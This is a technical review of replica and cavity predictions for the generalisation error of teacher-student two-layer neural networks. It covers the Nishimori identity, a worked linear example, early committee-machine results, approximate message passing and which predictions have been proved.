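# The generalisation error of teacher-student two-layer neural networks: replica and cavity predictions and what has been proved

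## The teacher-student set-up and the errors to be predicted

The generalisation error of a neural network is its average error on inputs that were absent from its training data. Nobody can calculate this error in advance for a network trained on real data, because the rule that produced the data is unknown. The teacher-student set-up uses a second neural network as the rule. A *teacher* network with random weights labels random inputs, and a *student* network of the same form learns from the labelled examples. Since the probability law of the weights, inputs and labels is explicit, the error of the best possible student is mathematically well defined, and for large networks it is often given by a formula.

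Physicists started asking this question in the late 1980s. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) traces the programme to Gardner and Derrida in 1989 and to Sompolinsky and co-workers in 1990, who applied methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Those methods produce formulas without proofs, and only some of the formulas were proved, decades later. Two-layer networks, with one hidden layer and one output, are the simplest case in which the student has internal features to learn, and they have received most of the attention.

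### The model

An input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher has k hidden units. Unit i has a weight vector w⁰ᵢ with d entries and a readout weight vᵢ, and the teacher's output is

λ⁰(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(w⁰ᵢ · x / √d),

where σ is the activation function, for instance the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). The label is y = λ⁰(x) + √Δ z, with z a standard Gaussian number, so Δ is the variance of the label noise. The entries of the weight vectors are independent draws from one distribution P_W with mean zero and variance one; Gaussian entries and random signs ±1 are the usual choices. The square roots keep every quantity of order one as the network grows. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, use exactly this form.

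Other papers vary this set-up. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) allows the label to be any function of the k hidden inputs w⁰ᵢ · x / √d. Its main example, the committee machine, sets all readout weights to one and outputs the majority vote of k hidden units that each output a sign. Maillard and colleagues take σ(x) = x², divide by k instead of √k, and put the noise inside the square.

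The student has the same architecture as the teacher and is given the correct d, k, σ, Δ and distribution P_W, but not the weights. Most calculations also give it the readout weights. There are only k of these, compared with kd inner weights, and in the experiments of Barbier and colleagues, having to learn them did not change the optimal error. Practitioners never know this much about the source of real data. The assumption is still useful because a student with less information cannot do better, so the result is a lower bound on the error.

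### The posterior and its normalising constant

Given the n training examples D = {(x_μ, y_μ)}, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights W:

P(W | D) = (1/Z(D)) · P_W(W) · Π_μ (2πΔ)^(−1/2) exp(−(y_μ − λ_W(x_μ))² / 2Δ).

This posterior favours weights that are plausible under P_W and whose outputs λ_W(x_μ) lie close to the labels. The constant Z(D), which physicists call the partition function, is the integral over all W of everything to its right. The free entropy is the average of ln Z(D) divided by the size of the system, for example f = E ln Z(D) / n, though some authors divide by d or kd.

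The calculations start with the free entropy per example, f. When the labels have Gaussian noise of variance Δ, the mutual information between the teacher's weights and the data, which measures how much the examples reveal about the teacher, is −f − ½ ln(2πeΔ) per example. The formula for the free entropy is an optimisation over a few quantities that describe how closely the student resembles the teacher, and their values at the optimum give the error.

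### Three notions of error

The symbol ⟨·⟩ denotes an average over the posterior, and E denotes an average over the teacher, the training data and a new example (x, y).

The **Bayes-optimal error** is ε_opt = E (y − ⟨λ_W(x)⟩)², where ⟨λ_W(x)⟩ is the average output of all students, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the conditional mean of y, which minimises expected squared error, so no other method can have a lower error on average, whatever its architecture or computing power. For wide networks, evaluating the error directly requires sampling a distribution over about d² variables, which *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) describes as a difficult task. This difficulty is a large part of the reason for wanting a formula.

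The **Gibbs error** is ε_Gibbs = E ⟨(y − λ_W(x))²⟩, the error of one student drawn at random from the posterior.

The **typical error of a loss-minimising student** is closer to ordinary practice. Such a student picks the weights that minimise a training loss, say

L(W) = ½ Σ_μ (y_μ − λ_W(x_μ))² + (c/2) ‖W‖²,

where the second term, weight decay, penalises large weights. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, treat this kind of problem by giving each W a probability proportional to exp(−βL(W)) and letting β grow until only the minimisers count. The resulting error takes nearly the same value for almost every data set, and that value is the typical one. The family contains the posterior as a special case: for Gaussian weights, β = 1/Δ and c = Δ reproduce it exactly. One caveat is that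 the loss can have many local minima. The large-β limit describes the lowest ones, and gradient descent may stop somewhere else.

### The Nishimori identity and the factor of two

The first two errors are related exactly through the Nishimori identity, which nearly every calculation and proof in this field uses. Under this identity, a student sampled from the posterior can replace the teacher in any average over the data, the teacher and other students sampled independently from the posterior, without changing the result. The identity holds because, by Bayes' rule, drawing a teacher and then its labels is equivalent to drawing the data set from its marginal distribution and then a teacher from the posterior given those data.

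Let λ⁰ be the teacher's noise-free output on a new input, and λ¹ and λ² the outputs of two independently sampled students. The identity gives E(λ¹)² = E(λ⁰)² and E λ¹λ² = E λ⁰λ¹. Expanding the squares,

ε_Gibbs − Δ = E(λ⁰ − λ¹)² = 2 [E(λ⁰)² − E λ⁰λ¹],

ε_opt − Δ = E(λ⁰)² − 2 E λ⁰λ¹ + E λ¹λ² = E(λ⁰)² − E λ⁰λ¹.

Hence ε_Gibbs − Δ = 2(ε_opt − Δ). This relation holds for every d, k and n, not only in the large-size limit. Averaging over the posterior halves the part of the error that comes from not knowing the teacher and does not change the noise term Δ. For example, with Δ = 0.1 and an optimal error of 0.15, a single sampled student has an error of 0.20.

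The identity and the factor of two both fail when the student's assumptions do not match the teacher, so in general neither can be assumed for a student that minimises a loss. The identity can still be used to test simulations. Barbier and colleagues ran two independent sampling chains on a ReLU network with d = 150 and k = 75 and compared the distance between the two students with the distance from student to teacher. The two distances became equal after enough steps.

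The factor is also specific to squared error. In classification, the error is usually the fraction of wrong labels, and the best prediction is then a majority vote of the sampled students. For a one-layer classifier, *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the error of that vote as arccos(r/√q)/π, where r is the normalised inner product (the *overlap*) between student and teacher and q is the overlap between two students. A single student errs with probability arccos(r)/π. Since q = r by the Nishimori identity, at r = 0.9 the error is about 10.2% for the vote and 14.4% for a single student, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio tends to √2 as r approaches 1.

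Papers differ in the factor they put in front of the squared error, in how they treat label noise, and in their notation, so their numbers need converting before they can be compared.

| Source | Letters for d, k, n | Meaning of their α | Factor | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubin and colleagues | n, K, m | n/d | ½ | left out |
| Cui and colleagues | d, k₁, n | n/d | 1 | included |
| Nwemadji and colleagues | N, K, P | n/(kd), with a tilde | 1, or ¼ for classification | included |
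| Maillard and colleagues | d, m, n | n/d² | k/2 | subtracted |
| Barbier and colleagues | d, k, n | n/d² | 1 | included |

The "Meaning" column uses d, k and n as defined in this section. The unusual factor k/2 makes the error one with no data and zero when the student has recovered all it needs. The factor ¼ converts the squared difference between ±1 labels into a rate of mistakes.

### Why fixed ratios give sharp limits, and which ratios

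Each example carries a bounded amount of information about the teacher. The student learns almost nothing about each unknown if n grows more slowly than the number of unknowns, and eventually learns almost everything if n grows faster. When the ratio of the two is fixed, the error falls between these extremes and is a non-trivial function of the ratio.

The curve is sharp because the quantities that determine it are averages over very many terms. For example, the overlap (1/d) w · w⁰ between a student's weight vector and a teacher's is a mean over d coordinates. Its fluctuations vanish as d grows, so one large data set gives practically the same error as any other. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) cites proofs of this concentration in great generality for the Bayes-optimal setting. When the inputs are Gaussian, the hidden inputs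 of student and teacher are jointly Gaussian with covariances equal to the overlaps, so the error depends on the weights only through the overlaps.

Three scalings recur in the literature.

With **k fixed and n ~ d**, the teacher has kd weights and the ratio α₁ = n/d stays constant. The problem reduces to finding the overlaps, which form a k × k table of fixed size. The committee machine belongs to this regime. Nwemadji and colleagues study a closely related regime, where k is large but much smaller than d, and hold n/(kd) fixed.

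When **k ~ d and n ~ d**, the width ratio γ = k/d is also constant. There are order d² weights but only order d examples, so the student cannot determine the weights. Cui and colleagues conjecture that no method generalises better here than well-tuned linear regression.

When k ~ d and n ~ d², the ratio α₂ = n/d² is constant, and there are comparable numbers of examples and weights. Physicists call this being near interpolation, the point at which a network has about as many adjustable weights as examples to fit. The table of overlaps grows with the network, so there is no longer an obvious short list of numbers to solve for. This is the main reason the wide case took so long to analyse.

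The last two scalings differ greatly even for small networks. A network with d = 150 and k = 75 has 11,250 inner weights. For this network, α₁ = 1 corresponds to 150 examples and α₂ = 1 to 22,500.

### Splitting the activation function into parts

What a wide network can learn at each scaling depends on the shape of σ, and the Hermite expansion makes this precise. The Hermite polynomials He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x and so on are uncorrelated with one another when x is a standard Gaussian. Any reasonable activation is a sum of them,

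σ(x) = Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(x), with μ_ℓ = E[He_ℓ(z) σ(z)],

and the mean of σ² under Gaussian input is Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ²/ℓ!. The Hermite coefficients μ₁, μ₂, ... therefore measure how much of the activation is linear, quadratic and so on. The constant μ₀ only shifts the output, and most papers subtract it. For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) and the mean square is ½, which leaves the centred version with variance ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

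| Part of centred ReLU | μ_ℓ | Variance μ_ℓ²/ℓ! | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.5 | 0.250 | 73% |
| quadratic | 0.399 | 0.080 | 23% |
| cubic | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| quartic | −0.399 | 0.007 | 2% |
| all higher parts | | 0.005 | 1% |

The expansion splits the teacher's output in the same way. The linear part depends on the weights only through one vector of d numbers, Σᵢ vᵢ w⁰ᵢ, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn about it. The quadratic part depends on a symmetric d × d matrix with about d²/2 entries, so learning about it takes n ~ d² examples. The cubic and higher parts involve arrays with d³ entries or more, which d² examples are too few to determine entry by entry. Barbier and colleagues argue that these parts act as extra noise unless the student lines up its own hidden units with the teacher's, which is called specialisation.

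For a ReLU teacher whose readout weights have mean zero and variance one, a student that learns the linear part perfectly and nothing else has an error of about 0.091 above the label noise. Learning the quadratic part perfectly as well reduces this to about 0.011. The quadratic part is larger when the readout weights have a non-zero mean. If they all equal one, its variance grows by a factor 1 + γ.

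### What counts as a prediction and what counts as a proof

In this report, a *prediction* is an explicit formula for the limiting error, or for the free entropy behind it, derived using steps that nobody has justified for that model. The most common of these steps is the replica trick, which computes averages of whole-number powers of Z(D) and extrapolates to power zero. A *proof* establishes the same limit as a theorem with stated hypotheses.

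Aubin and colleagues used the replica trick to guess the free entropy of a network with few hidden units. In the same paper, they proved the formula for weights from a bounded distribution, a bounded and smooth output function, Gaussian inputs and a little label noise. Their theorem also needs one technical assumption that they could not prove, so it is conditional, which is easy to miss when later papers cite it.

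For wide networks, most of the results are predictions without proofs. According to *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), only a few rigorous results exist for k ~ d, in simpler settings. Cui and colleagues label their central steps as conjectures. Barbier and colleagues state theirs as the hypothesis that, on a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of several sampled students become jointly Gaussian. Some formulas are meant only as approximations. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, presents an "effective theory" that approximates the optimal error. Agreement with simulations can support such a formula, but a proof would have to start from a different formula or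 show that the approximation becomes exact in the limit.

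## The replica calculation for a network with few hidden units

Suppose k stays fixed while d and n grow together at a constant ratio α₁ = n/d. The error then depends on the weights only through a k × k matrix of overlaps, which the replica calculation determines. The calculation starts from the free entropy, defined here per input dimension as f = lim E ln Z(D)/d, and ends with a formula that replaces the integral over all kd weights with integrals over k variables.

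Aubin and colleagues carry out the calculation for any labelling rule P_out(y | h), the probability of the label y given the list of hidden inputs h = (h₁, …, h_k), where hᵢ = wᵢ · x/√d. For a network with Gaussian label noise, P_out is a Gaussian density of variance Δ centred on the network's output.

### Replacing a logarithm by moments

Each new example multiplies Z(D) by a random factor, so Z(D) behaves like a long product of random numbers, whose average can be far from its typical value. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) illustrates this with an exercise on the product of N numbers drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. The average of the product is 1.5ᴺ, but the typical product is about 1.472ᴺ, because the average logarithm of one factor is 2 ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.386. At N = 1000 the average is about two hundred million times the typical value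 because of rare, enormous products. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and its average is also its typical value. The calculation therefore needs E ln Z rather than ln E Z, which is only an upper bound on E ln Z.

Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, while averages of whole-number powers are often easy. The replica trick connects the two. Since Zᵖ = exp(p ln Z) ≈ 1 + p ln Z for small p,

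E ln Z = lim_{p→0} (1/p) ln E Zᵖ.

This identity is exact, but physicists apply it using two steps that it does not justify. They let d go to infinity before p goes to zero, although the limits in the identity are in the other order. They also compute E Zᵖ only for positive integers p and assume that the resulting expression holds as p goes to zero. A function's values at the integers do not determine it elsewhere. For example, sin(πp) is zero at every integer, but adding it to (1/d) ln E Zᵖ would change f by π.

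### The replicated partition function

For whole p, Zᵖ is the partition function of p students, called replicas, that all see the same data. The average over data also runs over the labels, which the teacher W⁰ generates with the same P_out, and over the teacher, which comes from the same distribution P_W. The teacher therefore enters as one more copy, with index 0:

E Zᵖ = E_X ∫ ∏_{a=0}^{p} dWᵃ P_W(Wᵃ) ∏_μ ∫ dy ∏_{a=0}^{p} P_out(y | h_μᵃ).

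Nothing in this expression tells the teacher apart from the students.

The inputs come next. For given weights, the hidden inputs of all p + 1 networks on one example are sums of Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are the overlaps

Qᵃᵇᵢₗ = (1/d) wᵢᵃ · wₗᵇ,

which form one k × k matrix Qᵃᵇ for each pair of networks. This step is exact at every d. Lucibello and Malatesta add that in the large-d limit only the mean and variance of the input entries matter, so random ±1 inputs lead to the same result.

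Different examples are independent, and each contributes the same factor

J(Q) = ∫ dy E_h ∏_{a=0}^{p} P_out(y | hᵃ), with h Gaussian of covariance Q.

The weights now matter only through Q. The probability that p + 1 independent draws from P_W have the overlaps Q is about exp(d S(Q)) for some function S, which the calculation obtains by introducing a conjugate variable for every overlap. Collecting the pieces,

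E Zᵖ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ d [S(Q) + α₁ ln J(Q)] }.

The average couples the replicas, which were independent in Z(D), through Q. It also separates the input coordinates and the examples, whereas in Z(D) the shared inputs coupled all the weights.

The integral runs over a small set of distinct overlaps, and their number does not depend on d. For k = 2 and p = 3 there are 36. The largest value of the exponent therefore dominates the integral as d grows. For integer p and fixed k, this is an ordinary application of Laplace's method and raises no difficulty in principle.

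### The replica-symmetric assumption and the limit of zero replicas

Taking p to zero requires the maximum as an explicit function of p, which a general table of overlaps between p + 1 networks does not provide. The calculation therefore assumes replica symmetry, a guess that at the maximum any two different networks, including the teacher, have the same k × k overlap matrix q.

Under this guess the hidden inputs of network a take a simple form,

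hᵃ = q^{1/2} ξ + (I − q)^{1/2} uᵃ,

where I is the identity matrix, ξ is a standard Gaussian vector that all the networks share, and uᵃ is a private one. (Each network's overlap with itself is the identity because the weights are independent with variance one. In the calculation this follows from the requirement that E Z⁰ = 1.) Given ξ and y, the networks are independent, so the factor for one example becomes

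J = ∫ dy E_ξ g(y, ξ)^{p+1}, where g(y, ξ) = E_u P_out(y | q^{1/2} ξ + (I − q)^{1/2} u).

The number of replicas is now an exponent, which can take any real value. For small p, g^{p+1} ≈ g + p g ln g. The first term integrates to one, so ln J ≈ p ∫ dy E_ξ g ln g. The weights' part of the exponent simplifies in the same way, with a k × k matrix r conjugate to q. (This r is not the student–teacher overlap that the same letter denoted for the one-layer classifier.) Dividing by p and letting p go to zero gives the replica-symmetric formula:

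**f = sup_r inf_q { ψ(r) + α₁ Ψ(q) − ½ Tr(rq) }.**

Here r ranges over positive semi-definite matrices, and q over those for which I − q is also positive semi-definite. The calculation produces a stationary point but does not determine which one, so it also does not determine the order "sup, then inf". Aubin and colleagues call this a known ambiguity of the method and choose the order that matches their conditional theorem.

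### The two small problems inside the formula

The functions ψ and Ψ are free entropies too, of estimation problems with only k unknowns each.

The first problem concerns the k weights attached to a single input coordinate. Draw a vector w₀ from P_W and observe it through Gaussian noise, Y = r^{1/2} w₀ + Z. Then

ψ(r) = E ln ∫ dw P_W(w) exp(Yᵀ r^{1/2} w − ½ wᵀ r w).

The matrix r acts as a signal strength: it measures how clearly the whole data set reveals these k weights.

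The second problem concerns a single training example. Draw two standard Gaussian vectors V and U, reveal V, and observe one label y drawn from P_out(· | q^{1/2} V + (I − q)^{1/2} U). Then

Ψ(q) = E ln ∫ Du P_out(y | q^{1/2} V + (I − q)^{1/2} u),

where Du denotes the standard Gaussian measure. The known part q^{1/2} V stands for what a student with overlap q can already predict about the hidden inputs, and the rest is what the label can still teach it.

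Setting the derivatives of the formula to zero couples the two problems:

q = 2∇ψ(r), r = 2α₁ ∇Ψ(q).

The first equation gives the overlap a student reaches when it observes every weight at signal strength r. The second gives the signal strength that α₁ examples per dimension provide to a student that already has overlap q. If the equations have several solutions, the one with the highest free entropy describes the posterior.

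Solving them numerically requires integrals over at least k variables, which quickly becomes laborious as k grows. For committee machines the usual shortcut is to look for solutions of the form q = q_d I + (q_a/k) 11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. Two numbers then replace the k(k+1)/2 independent entries of q. A positive q_d means the student's units have specialised.

### Reading the error off the overlap

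For squared loss, the Bayes-optimal error above the noise is E(λ⁰)² − E λ⁰λ¹, where λ⁰ and λ¹ are the outputs of the teacher and of one sampled student on a new input. The hidden inputs of each network have identity covariance, and their covariance with those of the other network is the optimal q, so the error is a Gaussian integral over 2k variables. With one hidden unit, the integral has a closed form, which is 1 − q for a linear unit and ½ − [√(1 − q²) + q(π − arccos q)]/2π for a ReLU unit. At q = 0.9, these errors are 0.100 and 0.045.

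For a single unit that outputs a sign, Lucibello and Malatesta use a geometric argument instead of the integral. The student misclassifies exactly the inputs that lie between its decision boundary and the teacher's. The two boundaries meet at the same angle θ as the two weight vectors, and the inputs have no preferred direction, so a sampled student errs with probability θ/π = arccos(q)/π. For a committee machine with k = 2, the integral is four-dimensional, and Aubin and colleagues evaluate it by Monte Carlo.

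The formula gives the value of the free entropy, but this last step also requires showing that the overlap of an actual student concentrates on the q that attains that value. Aubin and colleagues prove this for a student given a small amount of extra information about the teacher's weights. Without that information, the overlap can be ambiguous. If the output depends only on h², for instance, the weight vectors w and −w fit the data equally well, so the overlap can be +q or −q. A similar ambiguity arises when relabelling the hidden units leaves the output unchanged. Neither ambiguity affects the error.

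### Why replica symmetry is plausible for the Bayes-optimal student

Replica symmetry requires that two students resemble each other as much as either resembles the teacher, and that this common overlap take a single value.

The first requirement follows from the Nishimori identity. Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, started with separate symbols for the teacher–student and student–student overlaps, and found that setting the two overlaps equal always solves the equations in the Bayesian case.

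The second requirement could still fail if the posterior split into distant clusters, since two students would then have one overlap inside a cluster and another across clusters. A short argument for k = 1 shows why this is unlikely. Give the student a faint noisy copy of the teacher's weights, √ε w⁰ plus standard Gaussian noise. The average overlap m then increases with ε at the rate

dm/dε = (1/d) Σ_{j,l} E [Cov(w_j, w_l)]²,

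where Cov is the covariance of two weights under the posterior. In a posterior split into distant clusters, most pairs of weights would have a covariance of order one. The sum would contain about d² such terms, and m would rise at a rate proportional to d. But m cannot exceed one, so this can happen only in a vanishingly small range of ε. Aubin and colleagues average over small perturbations of this type to prove that the overlap concentrates, and it is here that they need their unproved assumption.

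The argument relies on the labels coming from a teacher whose law the student knows, so it fails without a teacher. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, discuss one unit with weights ±1 that has to fit completely random labels. Gardner and Derrida had found that replica symmetry predicts a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27 examples per weight. That is impossible, because there are 2ᵈ weight vectors and each random label eliminates half of those remaining on average, so practically none survive once n exceeds d. Replica symmetry therefore has to break in this problem.

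Even with a teacher, the argument covers only the solution that dominates the posterior. For binary weights, Schwarze and Hertz (1992), in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, found a competing solution that generalises poorly and whose replica-symmetric entropy becomes negative at low noise. The entropy of binary weights cannot be negative, so the replica-symmetric description of that solution is wrong at low noise.

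### One linear unit, worked through

The simplest case is k = 1 with a linear output, y = w⁰ · x/√d + √Δ z, and Gaussian weights. All the matrices become numbers, and both small problems have closed forms:

ψ(r) = ½ r − ½ ln(1 + r), Ψ(q) = −½ ln[2πe(Δ + 1 − q)].

Differentiating gives

q = r/(1 + r), r = α₁/(Δ + 1 − q).

Take α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5. Starting from q = 0 and substituting back and forth, q runs through 0.571, 0.683, 0.710 and 0.717 and settles at 0.719, with r = 2.562. Alternatively, eliminating r leaves a quadratic equation for the error above the noise, E = 1 − q:

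E² + (α₁ + Δ − 1)E − Δ = 0.

With these numbers, E = (−1.5 + √4.25)/2 ≈ 0.281. The test error including label noise is 0.781 for the optimal student and 1.062 for a single student drawn from the posterior. The free entropy is −2.866 per dimension, which corresponds to 0.721 nats, or about one bit, of information from the data per weight.

The same equations give the whole learning curve at Δ = 0.5:

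| α₁ = n/d | r | q | Optimal error above noise | Gibbs error above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2.562 | 0.719 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 6.275 | 0.863 | 0.137 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.105 |

A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1 above the noise. At α₁ = 0.5, a single sampled student has a larger error than this, but the average over the posterior has a smaller one. Without label noise, the quadratic gives E = 1 − α₁ up to α₁ = 1 and zero afterwards, as expected, because d exact linear equations determine d unknowns.

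This model also shows the doubtful limit at work. Fix the length of every weight vector at √d, which does not change the final answer. The replica-symmetric exponent is then explicit for every p:

(1/d) ln E Zᵖ → ½[p ln(1 − q) + ln(1 + pq)] − (α₁/2)[p ln(2π(Δ + 1 − q)) + ln(p + 1)],

with q at the stationary point, where

(1 + p) q / [(1 − q)(1 + pq)] = α₁/(Δ + 1 − q).

For α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the overlap is 0.618 at p = 3, 0.637 at p = 2 and 0.667 at p = 1. Continuing the expression to p = 0 gives 0.719, the value already found. Stopping at p = 1 replaces E ln Z with ln E Z, which physicists call the annealed approximation. Here it would give an error of 0.333, almost a fifth too high.

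For a linear unit, one can check the result without replicas. The posterior is Gaussian, the optimal student is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and its error above the noise is the average eigenvalue of the matrix (1 + XᵀX/(dΔ))⁻¹, where the rows of X are the inputs. Random matrix theory gives the same quadratic equation for this error as the replica calculation. The unproved steps therefore lead to the correct result for a linear unit, but this is weak evidence that they do so for networks whose equations have several competing solutions.

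### The early calculations

Elizabeth Gardner applied the replica trick to the perceptron, a network with a single unit, to measure the set of weights that fit given examples. Earlier work on networks as memories fixed the weights and let the units fluctuate. The approach she developed with Bernard Derrida instead lets the weights fluctuate and treats the examples as fixed disorder, as Marc Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) describes. One can then compute how many networks make a given number of errors, and how similar those networks are to one another.

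Their best-known results concern random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Zdeborová (2018) traces the one-unit teacher–student problem to one of their papers, where the teacher appears as "Model B". *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) applied the replica method to the same problem with noisy examples and studied how noise in the training process affects generalisation.

A few years later, in a 1992 paper, Schwarze and Hertz treated a committee machine with a tree structure, in which each hidden unit receives its own separate group of inputs. Different units are then uncorrelated, and two overlaps are enough. When k is large, the part of the free energy that depends on the examples is the same as for a single unit, with q replaced by (2/π) arcsin q. For the fully connected machine, where every unit receives all the inputs, they solved only the annealed approximation.

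Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, then gave the full replica result for large k, assuming replica symmetry and the two-number form of the overlap matrix. The annealed approximation in their earlier work had correctly predicted the main features, including a sudden drop in error when the hidden units specialise. In the replica solution, however, the drop occurs at considerably different sample sizes, and the error before the drop depends on the training noise, which the approximation had missed. Schwarze published the details the same year in *Learning a rule in a multilayer neural network*, which Aubin and colleagues describe as, to the best of their knowledge, the first calculation of this free entropy for the committee machine.

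In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina (1995) divided the weight space of the tree machine into cells, each containing the networks that assign the same hidden-unit signs to every training example. Counting cells by size requires a second set of replicas and a second continuation from whole numbers. For a large machine, they found an error of about 1.25/α when α, the number of examples per weight, is large but much smaller than k. Schwarze and Hertz had obtained the same law with the standard method. Monasson and Zecchina also conjectured that the error falls to half this value once α reaches the order of k, because only one cell then remains.

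None of these papers gave an efficient algorithm guaranteed to reach the predicted error. This made the predictions hard to test and left open whether a student with limited computing time could reach that error.

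## The cavity method, message passing and the learning curves of committee machines

The cavity method removes one small piece of the problem, works out how the rest acts on that piece, and requires the results to be consistent for all pieces. It leads to the same equations as the replica calculation without averaging powers of Z(D), and a computer can run its intermediate steps on a particular data set. Mézard's 1989 paper used it to rederive Gardner's results for a single unit. The version below, for a fixed number k of hidden units, follows Aubin and colleagues.

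### Removing one example, then one input coordinate

The cavity method removes one example (x, y) from the data set. The posterior given the remaining examples does not depend on x, so for a student W sampled from it, the hidden inputs h = Wx/√d on this example are sums of d small terms with random coefficients. If the weights are only weakly correlated under this posterior, h is Gaussian with mean ω = Ŵx/√d and covariance V = I − q, where Ŵ is the posterior mean of the weights and q is the k × k overlap matrix.

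The main assumption here is that the weights are weakly correlated. For k = 1, h has nearly the same variance on every input x only if (1/d²) Σ Cov(w_j, w_l)² vanishes. The same sum appears in the argument for replica symmetry, so this form of the cavity method also assumes that it vanishes.

Putting the example back multiplies the density of h by P_out(y | h). The mean of h then moves from ω to ω + Vg, with

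g(ω, y, V) = V⁻¹ (E[h | y] − ω).

For a linear unit with label noise Δ, g is (y − ω)/(Δ + V), the prediction error divided by its expected variance.

Next, remove input coordinate i together with the k weights wᵢ attached to it. Restoring the coordinate adds x_{μi} wᵢ/√d to the hidden inputs of every example μ, and these additions are small enough for a second-order expansion. Over all n examples, the log-probability of wᵢ gains

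Bᵀwᵢ − ½ wᵢᵀ r wᵢ, with B = Σ_μ x_{μi} g_μ/√d and r = α₁ E[g gᵀ].

The vector B is a sum of n small terms, so it is Gaussian as well. For a Bayes-optimal student, its mean is r w⁰ᵢ and its covariance is r. The data therefore affect wᵢ in the same way as one noisy observation of the teacher's weights w⁰ᵢ at signal strength r. Estimating w⁰ᵢ from this observation is the first of the two small problems in the replica formula. Its solution gives the posterior mean ŵᵢ, and the average of ŵᵢŵᵢᵀ over all coordinates must equal the q assumed at the start. These conditions are the two coupled equations of the replica calculation.

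### From the equations to an algorithm

On a given data set, the same reasoning leads to belief propagation, an iterative scheme that estimates each wᵢ many times, leaving out a different example each time. The Gaussian approximation reduces every estimate to a mean and a covariance, but there is still one estimate for each pair of a coordinate and an example, or 200 million at d = 10,000 and n = 20,000.

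Leaving out a single example changes an estimate only slightly. Aubin and colleagues therefore expand around the estimates that use all the examples, which leaves one set of numbers per coordinate and one per example, 30,000 in total. The result is approximate message passing (AMP). With one hidden unit, an iteration has four steps:

1. Predict the hidden input of each example: ω_μ = Σᵢ x_{μi} ŵᵢ/√d − V g_μ, with g_μ from the previous iteration.
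2. Compare the prediction with the label: g_μ = g(ω_μ, y_μ, V).
3. Collect the evidence about each weight: Tᵢ = ŵᵢ + (1/r) Σ_μ x_{μi} g_μ/√d.
4. Update ŵᵢ to the posterior mean of a weight whose noisy observation is Tᵢ, with noise variance 1/r, and V to the average posterior variance.

The subtraction in step 1 is the Onsager term. It removes the influence of example μ that ŵᵢ already contains from the previous iteration, which the algorithm would otherwise count as new evidence. With k units, ω_μ, g_μ and ŵᵢ become lists of k numbers, and V and r become k × k matrices. Each iteration multiplies by the n × d input matrix and its transpose, so its running time grows like nd. For larger k, the k-dimensional integrals in step 2 become the slowest part.

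### State evolution

As d grows with n/d fixed, the overlap between AMP's estimate and the teacher follows a deterministic recursion known as state evolution:

q^{t+1} = 2∇ψ(r^t), r^t = 2α₁∇Ψ(q^t).

These are the replica equations with an iteration index added. For the linear unit with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the successive overlaps found earlier by repeated substitution are therefore the predicted overlaps of AMP after one, two, three and four iterations. The corresponding errors above the noise are 0.429, 0.317, 0.290 and 0.283, which approach the optimal 0.281.

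Each fixed point of state evolution is a critical point of the replica-symmetric formula. AMP starts with almost no overlap and converges to the first stable fixed point it reaches, which determines the error it achieves in practice. The critical point with the highest free entropy gives the lowest error that any method can achieve, so AMP is optimal when it converges to that point.

State evolution has been proved, and *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) credits the proof for several hidden units to Gerbelot and Berthier (2023). In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input through a few projections, as it does for a network with few hidden units. The proof covers any fixed number of iterations as d grows, and it requires g to vary smoothly with the teacher's hidden inputs. A sign output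 is discontinuous, so it does not meet this condition as written, although Troiani and colleagues include a sum of signs among their examples.

The theorem covers only a fixed number of iterations, so it does not capture how committee machines specialise from a random start. A random starting guess has an overlap of about 1/√d with the teacher, which is 0.01 at d = 10,000 and counts as zero in the theorem. From exactly zero, the student learns only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors in the first iteration, because the label has the same average relation to every hidden unit. Every student unit then has the same overlap with every teacher unit, and later iterations preserve this equality. In actual runs, the student specialises when the unspecialised solution is unstable, because the small asymmetry of the starting guess then grows by a constant factor per iteration. Growth from 1/√d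 to order one takes about log d iterations, which exceeds any fixed number when d is large enough.

Troiani and colleagues address the same gap for labels that reveal no direction in the first iteration. They prove that, above a critical ratio, AMP finds the teacher's directions if it receives a hint of any fixed positive strength. They conjecture that a random start suffices, with about log d iterations. *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) instead linearises AMP into a matrix whose leading eigenvector starts to correlate with the teacher's weights at the same critical ratio.

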